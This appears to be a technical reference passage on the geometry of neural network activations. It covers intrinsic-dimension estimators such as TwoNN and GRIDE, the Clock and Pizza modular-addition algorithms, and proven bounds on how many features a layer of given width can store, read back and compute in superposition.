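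Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rise in estimated dimension in the language models to a point's near and far neighbours moving away from it by similar amounts. If a point's first two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, their ratio gives an estimate of 5.5 dimensions. Adding 1 to both distances brings the ratio closer to one and raises the estimate to 10.5, whereas multiplying both by the same factor would leave it unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer link the growing distances to the growing length of the activation vectors. But in the convolutional image networks the vectors mostly became shorter, so growing length cannot be the general explanation.

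The theorem shows that the estimates are not true dimensions, but they may still contain useful information. True dimension is defined in the limit of ever smaller distances, which no finite sample reaches. Consider a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Its dimension is two, but 1,000 random points on it are typically about 0.001 apart along its length, ten times its width, so TwoNN gives about one. If a layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about two. The true dimension is two throughout, but the new estimate reflects a real change. The layer has amplified variation that was previously too small to have much effect on the distances between neighbouring points.

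Schulte and Rügamer propose a similar alternative. Let $p_i$ be the share of the variance along principal component $i$. The entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ measures how evenly the variance is spread, and it rose and fell over the layers much as the intrinsic dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting both as measures of this spread. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) accepts their distinction and uses such layer-by-layer curves to study the geometry of the activations and the estimator's sensitivity to calibration.

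### A narrow set of prompts has a low dimension

A measured dimension describes a layer's response to a particular set of prompts. If the prompts vary in only three ways, the activations may vary in only three ways too, even if the layer could represent hundreds of variables. Lee and her co-authors controlled this variation with an artificial grammar that had 12 slots and 50 possible words for each. They filled the slots independently or drew the words for two, three or four neighbouring slots together, which left 12, 6, 4 or 3 independent choices. In trained models, the intrinsic dimension was higher when the sentences had more independent choices.

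Ma and his co-authors likewise found that the estimate grew as they added question types, up to 13. The text around a question also affects the estimate. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, tested models on the same questions with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The estimate usually rose until there were five to ten examples, then levelled off or fell. Models fine-tuned on the task had lower estimates than models given examples in the prompt, although the fine-tuned models were more accurate. Janapati and Ji note that another group found the opposite order, so it isn't settled which method gives the lower estimate.

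Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the vocabulary of a sample can change which of two kinds of text has the higher estimated dimension. They compared texts that ended in a noun with texts that ended in a preposition, using 10,000 texts of each kind and neighbourhoods of 128 points. In Qwen3-8B, a model of width 4,096, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. But the noun texts ended in over 2,600 different words, and the preposition texts in only about 43. When each sample had 25 final words and 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

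The explanation is that activations for the same word form a cluster. Let a sample of N texts contain n different final words, with N/n texts for each, and let GRIDE compare each point's neighbours number k/2 and k. There are three cases:

- If k is smaller than N/n, both neighbours can belong to the same word. The estimate then describes how the activation for one word varies with its context.
- If k is at least 2N/n, both neighbours must belong to other words. The estimate then describes how the clusters are arranged.
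- Between these values, the estimate mixes the two.

The change begins at n = N/k, or 78 words in this example. In the first comparison, the nouns had about four texts per word and the prepositions about 230, so the comparison was between the arrangement of the noun clusters and the variation inside the preposition clusters. Osman and colleagues varied the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000 and k from 16 to 512. When they plotted the estimates against the ratio of k to N/n, the curves for all values of k nearly coincided, with no fitted parameters. The clustering weakened in the last layers, where only 20% to 40% of a point's neighbours shared its final word in the most varied samples, though this was still far more than expected by chance.

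#### A ceiling set by the task

In neuroscience, Gao and colleagues derived a bound of this kind on linear dimension in 2017. Suppose that an experiment varies one parameter over a range of length L, and that responses to two settings a distance τ apart have an average correlation ρ(τ) across the recorded neurons. However many neurons the experimenters record, the participation ratio is at most about

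$$\frac{L}{\int\rho(\tau)^2\,d\tau}.$$

Averaging the covariance over all shifts of the parameter preserves the total variance and cannot increase the sum of squared eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is highest when the correlation depends only on the distance between settings. If $\rho(\tau)=e^{-\tau^2/2\lambda^2}$, the maximum is about 0.56 L/λ. For responses that stay correlated over a twentieth of the range (λ = L/20), this is about 11. The maxima multiply across parameters, so two such parameters allow about 127 dimensions.

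In recordings from monkeys reaching for targets, Gao and his co-authors found that neural activity was about as high-dimensional as so simple a task allowed, so its low dimension was not evidence of any limit in the brain. The same applies to Haiku's character count. The mean activations vary with a single parameter, and the six dimensions they occupy reflect how quickly they change along the line, not how many other variables the layer holds.

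### Discrete and sparse features

The limit on continuous variables does not constrain discrete ones. Schulte and Rügamer apply this distinction strictly to language models and conclude that the true intrinsic dimension of every layer of every model is zero. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has finite length, so there are only countably many possible prompts and activations, and a countable set has dimension zero.

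The estimators return positive numbers because they compare points at finite distances, where discrete variation can look continuous. If a layer had 20 independent yes-or-no features, each on half the time and written with equal strength in perpendicular directions, TwoNN would give about 9 from 10,000 random samples without duplicates. For 100 such features, it would give about 52. An estimate of ten is therefore evidence against a layer holding hundreds of independent features that all vary with similar strength over the prompts tested, but it is weak evidence against features that are faint, rarely active or strongly correlated with one another.

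The number of features differs most from the dimension when the features are sparse. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 represents 10,000 features, with exactly 20 active at a time at continuously varying strengths. Each activation lies in the 20-dimensional subspace spanned by its active features, so the activations together lie in a union of about 4 × 10⁶¹ such subspaces. A finite union has the dimension of its largest member, so the intrinsic dimension is 20. The linear dimension is 4,096 if the feature directions are in general position, and the participation ratio is about 2,900 if the directions are random and the features equally common, both well below the 10,000 features represented.

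| Activations | Linear dimension | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One angle on a circle | 2 | 1 |
| Haiku's character count | 6, for 95% of the variance | 1, treating the count as continuous |
| 20 yes-or-no features in perpendicular directions | 20 | 0 |
| 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, 20 active | 4,096 | 20 |

A low intrinsic dimension therefore does not rule out an algorithm with thousands of features, as long as few are active at once and the layer is wide enough for later components to read them. The dimension limits only how many active features can have continuously varying strengths at the same time.

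Even the number of active features is hard to measure. TwoNN would give about 20 only if a point's nearest neighbours had the same 20 active features. If features were independent, 10,000 samples would almost never include two with the same active set, because there are 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets. A point's neighbours would then lie in different subspaces from the point, as in the second of Osman's cases, and for features of similar strength the estimate would be well above 20. Real features are correlated and some are much more common than others, so the estimates of 5 to 37 don't directly give the number of active features.

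### Small directions

Counting only the components needed to reach 95% or 99% of the variance can leave out directions that matter, because a direction's effect also depends on the weights later layers apply to it. Suppose a layer's total variance is 1,000 and one direction holds a yes-or-no feature with the values 0.5 and −0.5. If the feature is on half the time, its variance is 0.25, or 0.025% of the total, and a 99% cutoff may well discard it. But if a later neuron has a weight of 20 on that direction, its input changes by 20 when the feature switches on.

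If researchers keep only the first k components of a layer's activations and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the later layers need at most k dimensions on those inputs. This upper bound holds whatever the neighbours' distances are. If they instead remove those k components and the behaviour fails, that shows only that the model uses them. In the Haiku study, researchers did the second kind of experiment on the six-dimensional subspace, so the result does not exclude a contribution from the directions outside it.

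#### How fast the variances decay

The small variances also contain information about the number of continuous variables. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The variance of the n-th principal component fell roughly as 1/n. They then proved how fast the variances must fall if the responses vary smoothly with the input.

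For one periodic variable, the argument takes two lines. Break the responses down into waves of frequency f with variance $v_f$. The average squared slope is proportional to the sum of $f^2v_f$, so if $v_f$ follows a power law, it must fall faster than $1/f^3$ for this sum to be finite. With d variables, about $f^d$ waves have a frequency of at most f, so the n-th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. The sum of $n^{2/d}v_n$ must then be finite, which requires $v_n$ to fall faster than

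$$n^{-(1+2/d)}.$$

With many input variables, the variances can decay almost as slowly as 1/n, but with a single variable they must decay faster than 1/n³. When Stringer and colleagues showed the mice simplified images with fewer variables, the variances did decay faster.

For a smooth code, a measured decay of $n^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1 therefore implies at least 2/(α − 1) continuous variables, or at least 20 if α = 1.1. This could contradict a claim that a layer encodes only a few continuous variables. However, the theorem applies to an infinite sequence of components, while a real layer has finitely many, and a smooth function can show slow decay over many components before the faster decay begins. A slope fitted to a few hundred components can therefore suggest a minimum number of variables but cannot prove it.

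### Two algorithms with the same dimensions

Even a perfect measurement of dimension may not distinguish two algorithms. For example, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by p. Each network placed the numbers on several circles. On each circle, the number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/p that differs between circles.

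The algorithm they called the Clock adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates, using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

and gives each possible answer c the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is highest for the correct answer.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, begins by averaging the two points:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\end{pmatrix}.$$

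The direction of the average contains half of the required angle. Its sign may be wrong, because the cosine in front can be negative, but absolute values remove the sign. They also double the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A layer of ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, and the resulting score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

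If a and b are almost opposite on the circle, their average lies near the centre and all the scores are close to zero. With p = 59, the first factor can be as small as 0.03. The network then has to rely on its other circles, where a and b are not opposite.

Dimension does not distinguish the two algorithms. In both, the embeddings on each circle have linear dimension two and, treating the numbers as continuous, intrinsic dimension one. The table of scores that each circle contributes also has rank two in both cases, because $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ expands into a term with $\cos(wc)$ and a term with $\sin(wc)$. A researcher who found the circles and recognised the Clock's ingredients could easily conclude that the network runs the Clock. On a single circle, the TwoNN estimate is infinite for both algorithms, because the numbers are evenly spaced and each point's two nearest neighbours are equally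 distant.

Zhong and his co-authors separated the algorithms by testing how the outputs depend on the inputs. They used two main measurements:

- They compared pairs with the same sum but different values of a − b. In the Clock, the correct answer's score is the same for all such pairs. In the Pizza, it shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.
- They compared how the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so both responses are identical. The Clock multiplies the embeddings together, so its response to a change in one depends on the other, and the two responses generally differ.

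A network with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock, while one whose attention weights were fixed at equal values behaved like the Pizza. Fixed equal weights can only average the two embeddings, which is the Pizza's first step. Attention weights that depend on the input let the network multiply one embedding by a function of the other.

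## How many features a layer can store and read back

A layer of width 4,096 has only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if few are active at once. The objection that an algorithm has "too many features for the width" is therefore about whether later components can recover the features they use. The width needed for recovery depends on how many features are active together, how they are read out, and whether the readout has to work for every input.

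### Two features in one dimension

The activation $h=f_1-f_2$ from the start of this reference stores two yes-or-no features in one dimension. Suppose that each feature is on with probability q, independently of the other. A ReLU readout returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It is wrong only when both are on and cancel, so its mean squared error for each feature is q². The feature's variance is q(1 − q), so the readout recovers a share

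$$1-\frac{q}{1-q}$$

of the variance. This is 99% for q = 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

For the best linear readout, the share is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and h. Their covariance is q(1 − q) and the variance of h is 2q(1 − q), which gives the constant 1/2 that Shi and colleagues report. A linear readout must respond as strongly to h = −1 as to h = 1, whereas ReLU outputs 0 for h = −1. A cutoff at h = 1/2 does as well as ReLU if the task is only to detect whether the first feature is on.

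### One linear readout for every input

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation is a sum of feature directions, $h=Wf$. Linear accessibility means each feature also has a readout vector $v_i$ whose inner product with $h$ is close to the feature's value.

They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero. The directions and readout vectors can be anything, but they must stay the same for all inputs and satisfy

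$$|v_i^\top Wf-f_i|<\varepsilon$$

for every feature i and every allowed f. For a fixed error ε, Garg and his co-authors prove two bounds on the width d:

- A width of order k² log m is enough.
- A width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, provided that $\varepsilon>\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$.

For the upper bound, they give each feature a random vector of signs and use it as both direction and readout. If no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can change a reading by at most ε. By the coin-toss calculation used earlier for telling items apart, this takes about $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions for m features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width if k is fixed, but doubling k quadruples the width needed for the same number of features.

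The lower bound has a longer proof:

1. Let M be the m × m table whose entry $v_i^\top w_j$ is the response of readout i to feature j. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1.
2. Take any m/(4k + 1) of the features. If d is too small, Alon's bound on approximate rank implies that this group contains an interfering pair, meaning that one feature's readout responds to the other by more than ε/k.
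3. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of linked pairs in a collection where every group of a certain size contains at least one. It implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some readout to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Turning on these k features moves the reading of an inactive feature by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

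Applying Alon's bound once to the whole table would reveal only one interfering pair, and the resulting bound would not grow with k.

The condition on ε limits which cases the lower bound covers. For a million features with 10 active, it covers errors above 0.07. With 100 active, it covers only errors above 2.24. A readout that always returns zero never has an error above 1, so the theorem gives no information about this second case. Garg et al. consider the restriction unimportant because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

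### Features with nearly parallel directions

Features whose directions overlap strongly can still be read back exactly, because a feature's readout vector doesn't have to point in the feature's own direction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (10, 1) are less than 6 degrees apart, but the readout vectors (1, −10) and (0, 1) recover both features exactly because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Proving that a million directions in a narrow layer must include some that overlap strongly is therefore not enough to show that the layer can't store and read back a million features.

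Garg and colleagues construct large sets of this kind by adding one long vector to every feature direction and another to every readout vector. This makes the feature directions nearly parallel to each other, and likewise the readout vectors, yet a width of order k² log m is still enough. The near-parallel directions don't affect their proof because it uses the table of responses instead of the overlaps between directions. Such arrangements need long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout must nearly align with its own feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

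### A bound with a known constant

The two theorems give only orders of magnitude. For a million features with 10 active, (k²/log k) log(m/k) is 500, so the necessary width is 500 times an unspecified constant. This rules out a width of 4,096 only if the constant is above 8.

A cruder argument has an explicit constant. It uses a version of the trace bound stated by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. If every readout responds to its own feature with exactly 1, the squared responses to other features average at least

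$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)},$$

which is about 1/d when m is much larger than d. Some readout must have at least this average. Its k largest unwanted responses add up to at least about $k/\sqrt d$, since for k² < m their sum is smallest when all the unwanted responses are equal in size. An input can activate exactly those k features, with signs that make the contributions add up. Keeping every error below 1/2 then requires

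$$d>\frac{mk^2}{m-1+k^2},$$

or roughly k² dimensions.

For a million features, this bound requires at least 100 dimensions when 10 features can be active at once and at least 9,901 when 100 can be. A layer of width 4,096 therefore cannot support a linear readout with errors below 1/2 on every input if more than 64 of these features can be active at once. The bound lacks the logarithm in Garg's theorem, so it is weaker when m is extremely large, but it rules out a specific number of features at a specific width.

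### Readouts with a cutoff

Yes-or-no features need less accuracy because their readings only have to be above a cutoff when the feature is on and below it when the feature is off. Garg and his co-authors prove a lower bound of the same order for this case. The bound also covers a readout followed by a bias and any increasing function, so the nearly quadratic growth in k remains even with a single ReLU neuron per feature.

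They state this result for k below $\sqrt m$, but the step that uses Alon's bound appears to need $k^2(4k+1)<m$, which limits k to at most 62 for a million features. The cruder argument covers larger k. With a cutoff, its bound holds with k − 1 in place of k, so 100 active features out of a million still need at least 9,706 dimensions.

A cutoff on a linear reading can fail to detect a feature even when the activation determines every feature. For example, a layer could store three yes-or-no features in a single dimension using the directions 1, 2 and 4. Each of the eight combinations produces a different number, so a lookup table could recover all three features. But no cutoff can detect the first feature, because that feature alone gives 1, which lies between no features (0) and the second feature alone (2).

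Borobia and colleagues prove that, in general, a linear readout with a cutoff fails for a feature exactly when some weighted average of activations with the feature on equals a weighted average of activations with it off. Checking whether this happens for a given set of directions is a linear programming problem.

They also applied a simpler sufficient condition for failure to 40 published matrices from layers of width 576 to 4,096. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, and 16 were output matrices of MLP layers. The condition showed that every matrix has some feature that becomes unreadable by the time 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. Matrices of random directions with the same shape reached this point 4 to 40 active features later. These numbers are for the worst feature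 on the worst input, and a sparse autoencoder's directions may not be the features the model uses.

### Collisions that no readout can resolve

The three directions at 120 degrees described earlier add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish three equally active features from none. For yes-or-no features, a cutoff works as long as at most two are on, but when all three are on it reads them all as off.

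Adding dimensions elsewhere does not fix this. If three of a million feature directions in a layer of width 4,096 add up to zero, the layer still cannot distinguish all three features being on at equal strength from all three being off. How much this matters depends on how often the three occur together. Three independent features that are each on in 1% of inputs are all on in one input in a million, but features that tend to occur together would cause the problem often.

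Spreading directions apart doesn't prevent this either, since these three are already as far apart as three directions can be. Borobia et al. give a more extreme example, in which several features share each of d perpendicular directions. The average interference is then as low as the trace bound allows, but no readout can distinguish features that share a direction.

If the active features can take any real values, a readout can recover every input with up to k active features only if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, because otherwise two different inputs produce the same activation. When there are more features than dimensions, the layer's width d must therefore be at least 2k. For example, a layer of width 4,096 that linearly represents more than 4,096 features cannot store arbitrary values for 2,049 active features, whatever the readout.

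### Searching for the active features

Some readouts need far fewer than k² dimensions. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and independently Donoho, showed in 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every input exactly if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Their method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation.

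The constants here are small. By a 2012 result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, slightly more than

$$2k\ln(m/k)+\tfrac54k$$

random dimensions are enough to recover any given input with high probability. For a million features, this is about 240 dimensions with 10 active and 1,970 with 100 active.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of readout for a million features with 100 active. It estimates that sparse search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, with a typical width of 4,096 in between. Both figures omit the constants, and the second comes from the theorem whose condition on ε fails in this case. The conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are too few for a linear readout is still correct if the readout must keep errors below 1/2 on every input, because the trace bound requires 9,901 dimensions.

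Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, which a single neuron cannot do. Several layers might approximate the solution step by step. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative methods, but it is unknown to what extent trained language models use them.

Sparse search also requires knowing the feature directions. In Barin-Pacela's experiments on artificial data, sparse search with the true directions recovered new combinations of features almost perfectly at every size tested. The directions that sparse autoencoders learned were substantially wrong, and sparse search still did worse with them than with the true ones. Failure to recover features from a layer can therefore result from poorly estimated directions, even if the layer is wide enough.

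### Typical inputs

The k² in the bounds for linear readouts comes from inputs chosen to make all the interference add up. In September 2026, Vompa analysed what happens without such bad luck. He fixes a set of k active features, draws all the directions at random, and uses each direction as its feature's readout. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the right values with probability at least 1 − δ if

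$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The requirement is now proportional to k instead of k². Vompa credits an earlier result with the same growth rate to Thomas and colleagues (2021), who studied a related model of computing with random vectors.

For a million features, an error of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions with 10 active features and 15,300 with 100. The coin-toss construction that works for every input needs 14 times as many dimensions with 10 active features and 145 times as many with 100. At a width of 4,096, this construction guarantees correct readings for only 4 active features, compared with 26 for Vompa's.

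With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 10 active features of strength 1, interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.05. For almost every feature, however, some set of 10 other features, with suitable signs, would shift its reading by about 0.72.

Vompa's probability is over the random choice of directions, with the active features fixed in advance. Averaging over inputs shows that most choices of directions work for most inputs, but only if the directions do not depend on which features occur together. Trained directions do depend on this. Related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so each strengthens the other's reading. This helps with familiar combinations and hurts with unusual ones. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

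The formula gives a sufficient width, so a narrower layer may still work. The trace bound limits accuracy on typical inputs. If k randomly chosen features are active with random signs, and every readout responds to its own feature with exactly 1, the mean squared interference across all readings is at least about k/d. With 100 active features and a width of 4,096, the root-mean-square error of any such linear readout is at least about 0.156. Random directions come very close to this minimum.

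### A million features at width 4,096

These results give very different widths for a million features. The linear readouts in the table must keep every error below 1/2.

| Readout and guarantee | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Any encoding and readout, 16-bit numbers, yes-or-no features | At least 12 | At least 92 |
| Sparse search, random directions, a given input | About 240 are enough | About 1,970 are enough |
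| Linear, random directions, a given input, 1% failure | About 1,530 are enough | About 15,300 are enough |
| Linear, every input | At least 100, and 22,105 are enough | At least 9,901, and 1,000,000 are enough |

The first row counts the possible sets of active features, about $2^{1468}$ when 100 are active. In the last row, one dimension per feature is enough for 100 active features, and the coin-toss construction would need more.

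With 10 active features, no bound in the table rules out a width of 4,096. Sparse search and a linear readout for typical inputs would both work at widths well below that. The proven bounds leave open whether some linear readout could handle every input, because 4,096 lies between the lower and upper bounds.

With 100 active features, a linear readout cannot keep its errors below 1/2 on every input, but sparse search still works. On typical inputs, whether a linear readout is good enough depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose the directions are random and all 100 active features have strength 1. A cutoff of 1/2 would wrongly report almost 700 inactive features as active. A cutoff of 0.7 would wrongly report only about four, but it would miss about three of the 100 active features. A later layer could use this readout if it needed only a rough list of the active features.

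### What the objection needs to establish

The number of active features k matters most and is hard to measure. Doubling k doubles the width in Vompa's formula and roughly quadruples the trace bound for every input. Researchers often set k themselves when they train a sparse autoencoder. Vompa allowed 32 active features per activation in his tests on the language model Qwen3-4B, and the dictionaries for Pythia-160m that Borobia and his co-authors examined allow 64. These limits don't measure how many features the model has active.

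An error in m has much less effect. Going from a million features to a billion raises the width in Vompa's formula by only 36%. But anyone raising the objection also needs to specify which features they are counting, because the number can depend on the method used to find them. The Pythia dictionaries describe a single layer with 5.3 to 85.3 times as many features as it has dimensions. It also matters which features appear together, because a collision between features that never do has no effect on the model.

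The last requirement is evidence about how later layers read the features and how accurately they must read them. A neuron in the next layer applies a linear readout and a simple nonlinear function. With a million yes-or-no features at width 4,096, single neurons therefore cannot detect every feature without error once 66 or more can be active in any combination. This limit contradicts a proposed algorithm only if the algorithm needs single neurons to detect every feature without error for all those combinations. Several layers together might instead search for the active features, and a model that makes occasional mistakes does not need a readout that works on every input.

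## How many features a layer can compute

A layer of width d can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, if few of them are active at once. Computing new features from stored ones can take far more width. The main proven limit on computing features comes from counting the bits in the network's parameters, not from how much the feature directions overlap.

### Counting the bits in the parameters

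Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a fixed architecture that can perform every task in a large class, given suitable parameters for each. They study two main classes of tasks on m yes-or-no features:

- Permutation: the outputs are the inputs in a different order, and the task specifies the order.
- Pairwise AND: each of m′ outputs is on exactly when two particular inputs are both on, and the task specifies the two inputs for each output.

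For a network that makes no errors, the proof uses the same kind of counting argument that Adler applied to query and key weights. Each function in the class needs its own parameter setting, and parameters stored in B bits have at most $2^B$ settings, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the size of the class.

There are m! permutations of m features, so the network needs at least

$$\log_2(m!)\approx m\log_2m-1.44\,m$$

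bits. Pairwise ANDs need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. For a million features and a million outputs, the counts are:

| | Permutation | Pairwise AND |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 18.5 million | 38.9 million |
| 8-bit parameters | 2.3 million | 4.9 million |
| Width, if they fill one square layer | 1,520 | 2,204 |

The last row depends on how the network arranges its parameters. A square layer of width d has d² weights, so L layers with p bits per weight hold $Lpd^2$ bits. Adler and Shavit treat L and p as constants, which gives a minimum width of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. Equivalently, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

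The minimum width depends strongly on the number of bits per weight and the number of layers. For the permutation, using 16-bit weights lowers the minimum width from 1,520 to 1,075, and using 100 layers of 8-bit weights lowers it to 152. If training could use only two bits per weight, a single layer would need a width of 3,040. A single square layer of width 4,096 with 8-bit weights holds 134 million bits, so the counting argument does not rule out arbitrary permutations of up to about 6.3 million features.

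Allowing errors lowers the requirement only slightly. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, one parameter setting can serve for two functions only if they differ on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count a set of functions that all differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. On the million inputs with a single active feature, at most $m!/((1-2\epsilon)m)!$ permutations differ from a given one on no more than 2ε of the inputs, so the class contains at least $((1-2\epsilon)m)!$ permutations that are far enough apart. With an error rate of 10%, the network still needs 14.5 million bits.

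The proof holds for any neuron function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the features are in superposition. It assumes that the task fixes the order of the outputs. Without that assumption, a network could compute a permutation by just copying its inputs. The order often isn't fixed for layers inside a trained network, because training can adapt the next layer to wherever a feature is. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bounds may overstate the difficulty when order doesn't matter. For pairwise ANDs, about half the requirement remains in that case, since specifying a million pairs without their order takes 20.4 million bits.

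### One task can be much cheaper than its class

A network with fewer than 18.5 million bits of parameters cannot compute every permutation of a million features, but the proof does not show which ones it fails on. The identity permutation needs almost no parameter bits, because in a network with residual connections, a layer with all-zero weights passes every feature on unchanged.

Some other permutations can be specified with nearly as few bits. For example, 1,048,576 features, of which one is active at a time, can each be represented by a different string of 20 signs. Flipping the signs in a fixed set of positions turns each feature's string into another feature's string, so it permutes the features. A layer can do this with 20 weights, each +1 or −1. An architecture able to perform every permutation would need 19.5 million bits, but this one needs only 20 because it covers just 1,048,576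 of them.

The bound alone therefore cannot rule out a particular algorithm in a particular trained network. A researcher would also have to show that the architecture cannot implement that particular function compactly. Counting the functions in the class doesn't show this, because each one adds equally to the count.

The bound is more useful when a task has no pattern. A network with 1% fewer bits than the permutation class requires can perform at most one permutation in $2^{185{,}000}$, so it would almost certainly fail on one chosen at random, without regard to the architecture. Memorising customers' randomly assigned account numbers is such a task. Most of what a language model learns has some regularity, so the relevant number of bits is smaller and usually unknown.

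### Computing every pair with few neurons

The simplest way to compute an AND is to give it its own neuron. For yes-or-no inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer neurons are enough when few inputs are on. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs i and j, a linear readout averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

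A simple version shows how much this saves. Let at most two inputs be on, and put each input into each neuron's subset with probability 0.24:

- If i and j are both on, every neuron in the average outputs 1, so the reading is exactly 1.
- If i and some third input are on, the reading is the share of these neurons whose subsets also contain the third input, which is about 0.24.
- If two inputs other than i and j are on, the reading is usually lower still.

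A cutoff at 1/2 gives the right answer unless a share that should be about 0.24 reaches 1/2 by chance. For 1,000 inputs, there are about 500 million combinations of a pair and a third input. By a Chernoff bound, the expected number of combinations where this error occurs falls below one at 2,375 neurons, so some choice of subsets has no errors. For a million inputs, about 4,830 neurons are enough for all 500 billion pairs. The paper's construction allows any fixed number of active inputs and any fixed error, and the number of neurons still grows like a power of log m.

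This does not contradict Adler and Shavit's bound. Computing all pairs in a fixed order is a single function, and specifying the only function in a class takes no bits. The readouts select particular pairs, and the neuron count does not include the readout weights.

Each input in this example has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, every neuron also picks up interference. Suppose d dimensions hold the inputs and the layer has d neurons. For two inputs to share any neurons, each must be in roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of the subsets, so a neuron reads about $m/\sqrt d$ inputs. Each reading has a mean squared interference of about $k/d$, where k is the number of active inputs, so the total per neuron is about $mk/d^{3/2}$. For fixed k, keeping this total small requires d to be about $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 for a million inputs.

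Hänni and colleagues give this exponent in their abstract, and Adler and Shavit also cite it. However, a theorem in the body of the Hänni paper states a smaller width, of order $\sqrt m$, which this calculation does not explain.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases is very likely to represent all the ANDs, provided that each input has its own coordinate. The readout for i and j adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one of the inputs is on, both groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are on, the neurons with matching signs respond more strongly. A network could therefore have usable ANDs before training, and training would only have to find the readouts.

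### Keeping errors from building up

A network with several layers usually has to put its new features back into superposition for the next layer, where they interfere again. If each layer passed on the errors it received and added its own, the errors would soon overwhelm the signal in a deep network.

As Borobia and colleagues stress, applying a cutoff can remove the errors and give the correct on-or-off value for each feature even where no linear readout is exact, so exact computation with yes-or-no features remains possible.

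A layer has fewer neurons than features, so it cannot give each feature its own cutoff. Adler and Shavit instead apply the cutoff to each neuron. Their network for permutations works as follows:

1. Each feature gets a random set of neurons, whose size is of order log m. The input to the layer is the sum of the active features' sets.
2. A linear map reads every feature by averaging over its set. Active features give about 1, and inactive features give small values, because two random sets overlap little.
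3. Two more linear maps put the m readings in their new order and write them back into sets of neurons. The designer multiplies all three maps together in advance, so the network needs only a d × d matrix.
4. A few ReLU steps set every neuron's value to 0 if it is small and to 1 if it is close to 1.

The last step works only if the width is large enough. An active feature adds about (log m)/d to the reading of each inactive one, and each neuron sums the readings of about (m log m)/d features. The error per neuron is therefore about $m\log^2m/d^2$, which stays below 1/4 if d is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt m\log m$. This width exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. For a million features, $\sqrt m\log m$ is about 13,800 before the constant factor, while the lower bound for one layer of 8-bit weights is 1,520. A width of 4,096 is therefore above the lower bound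 but too small for this construction.

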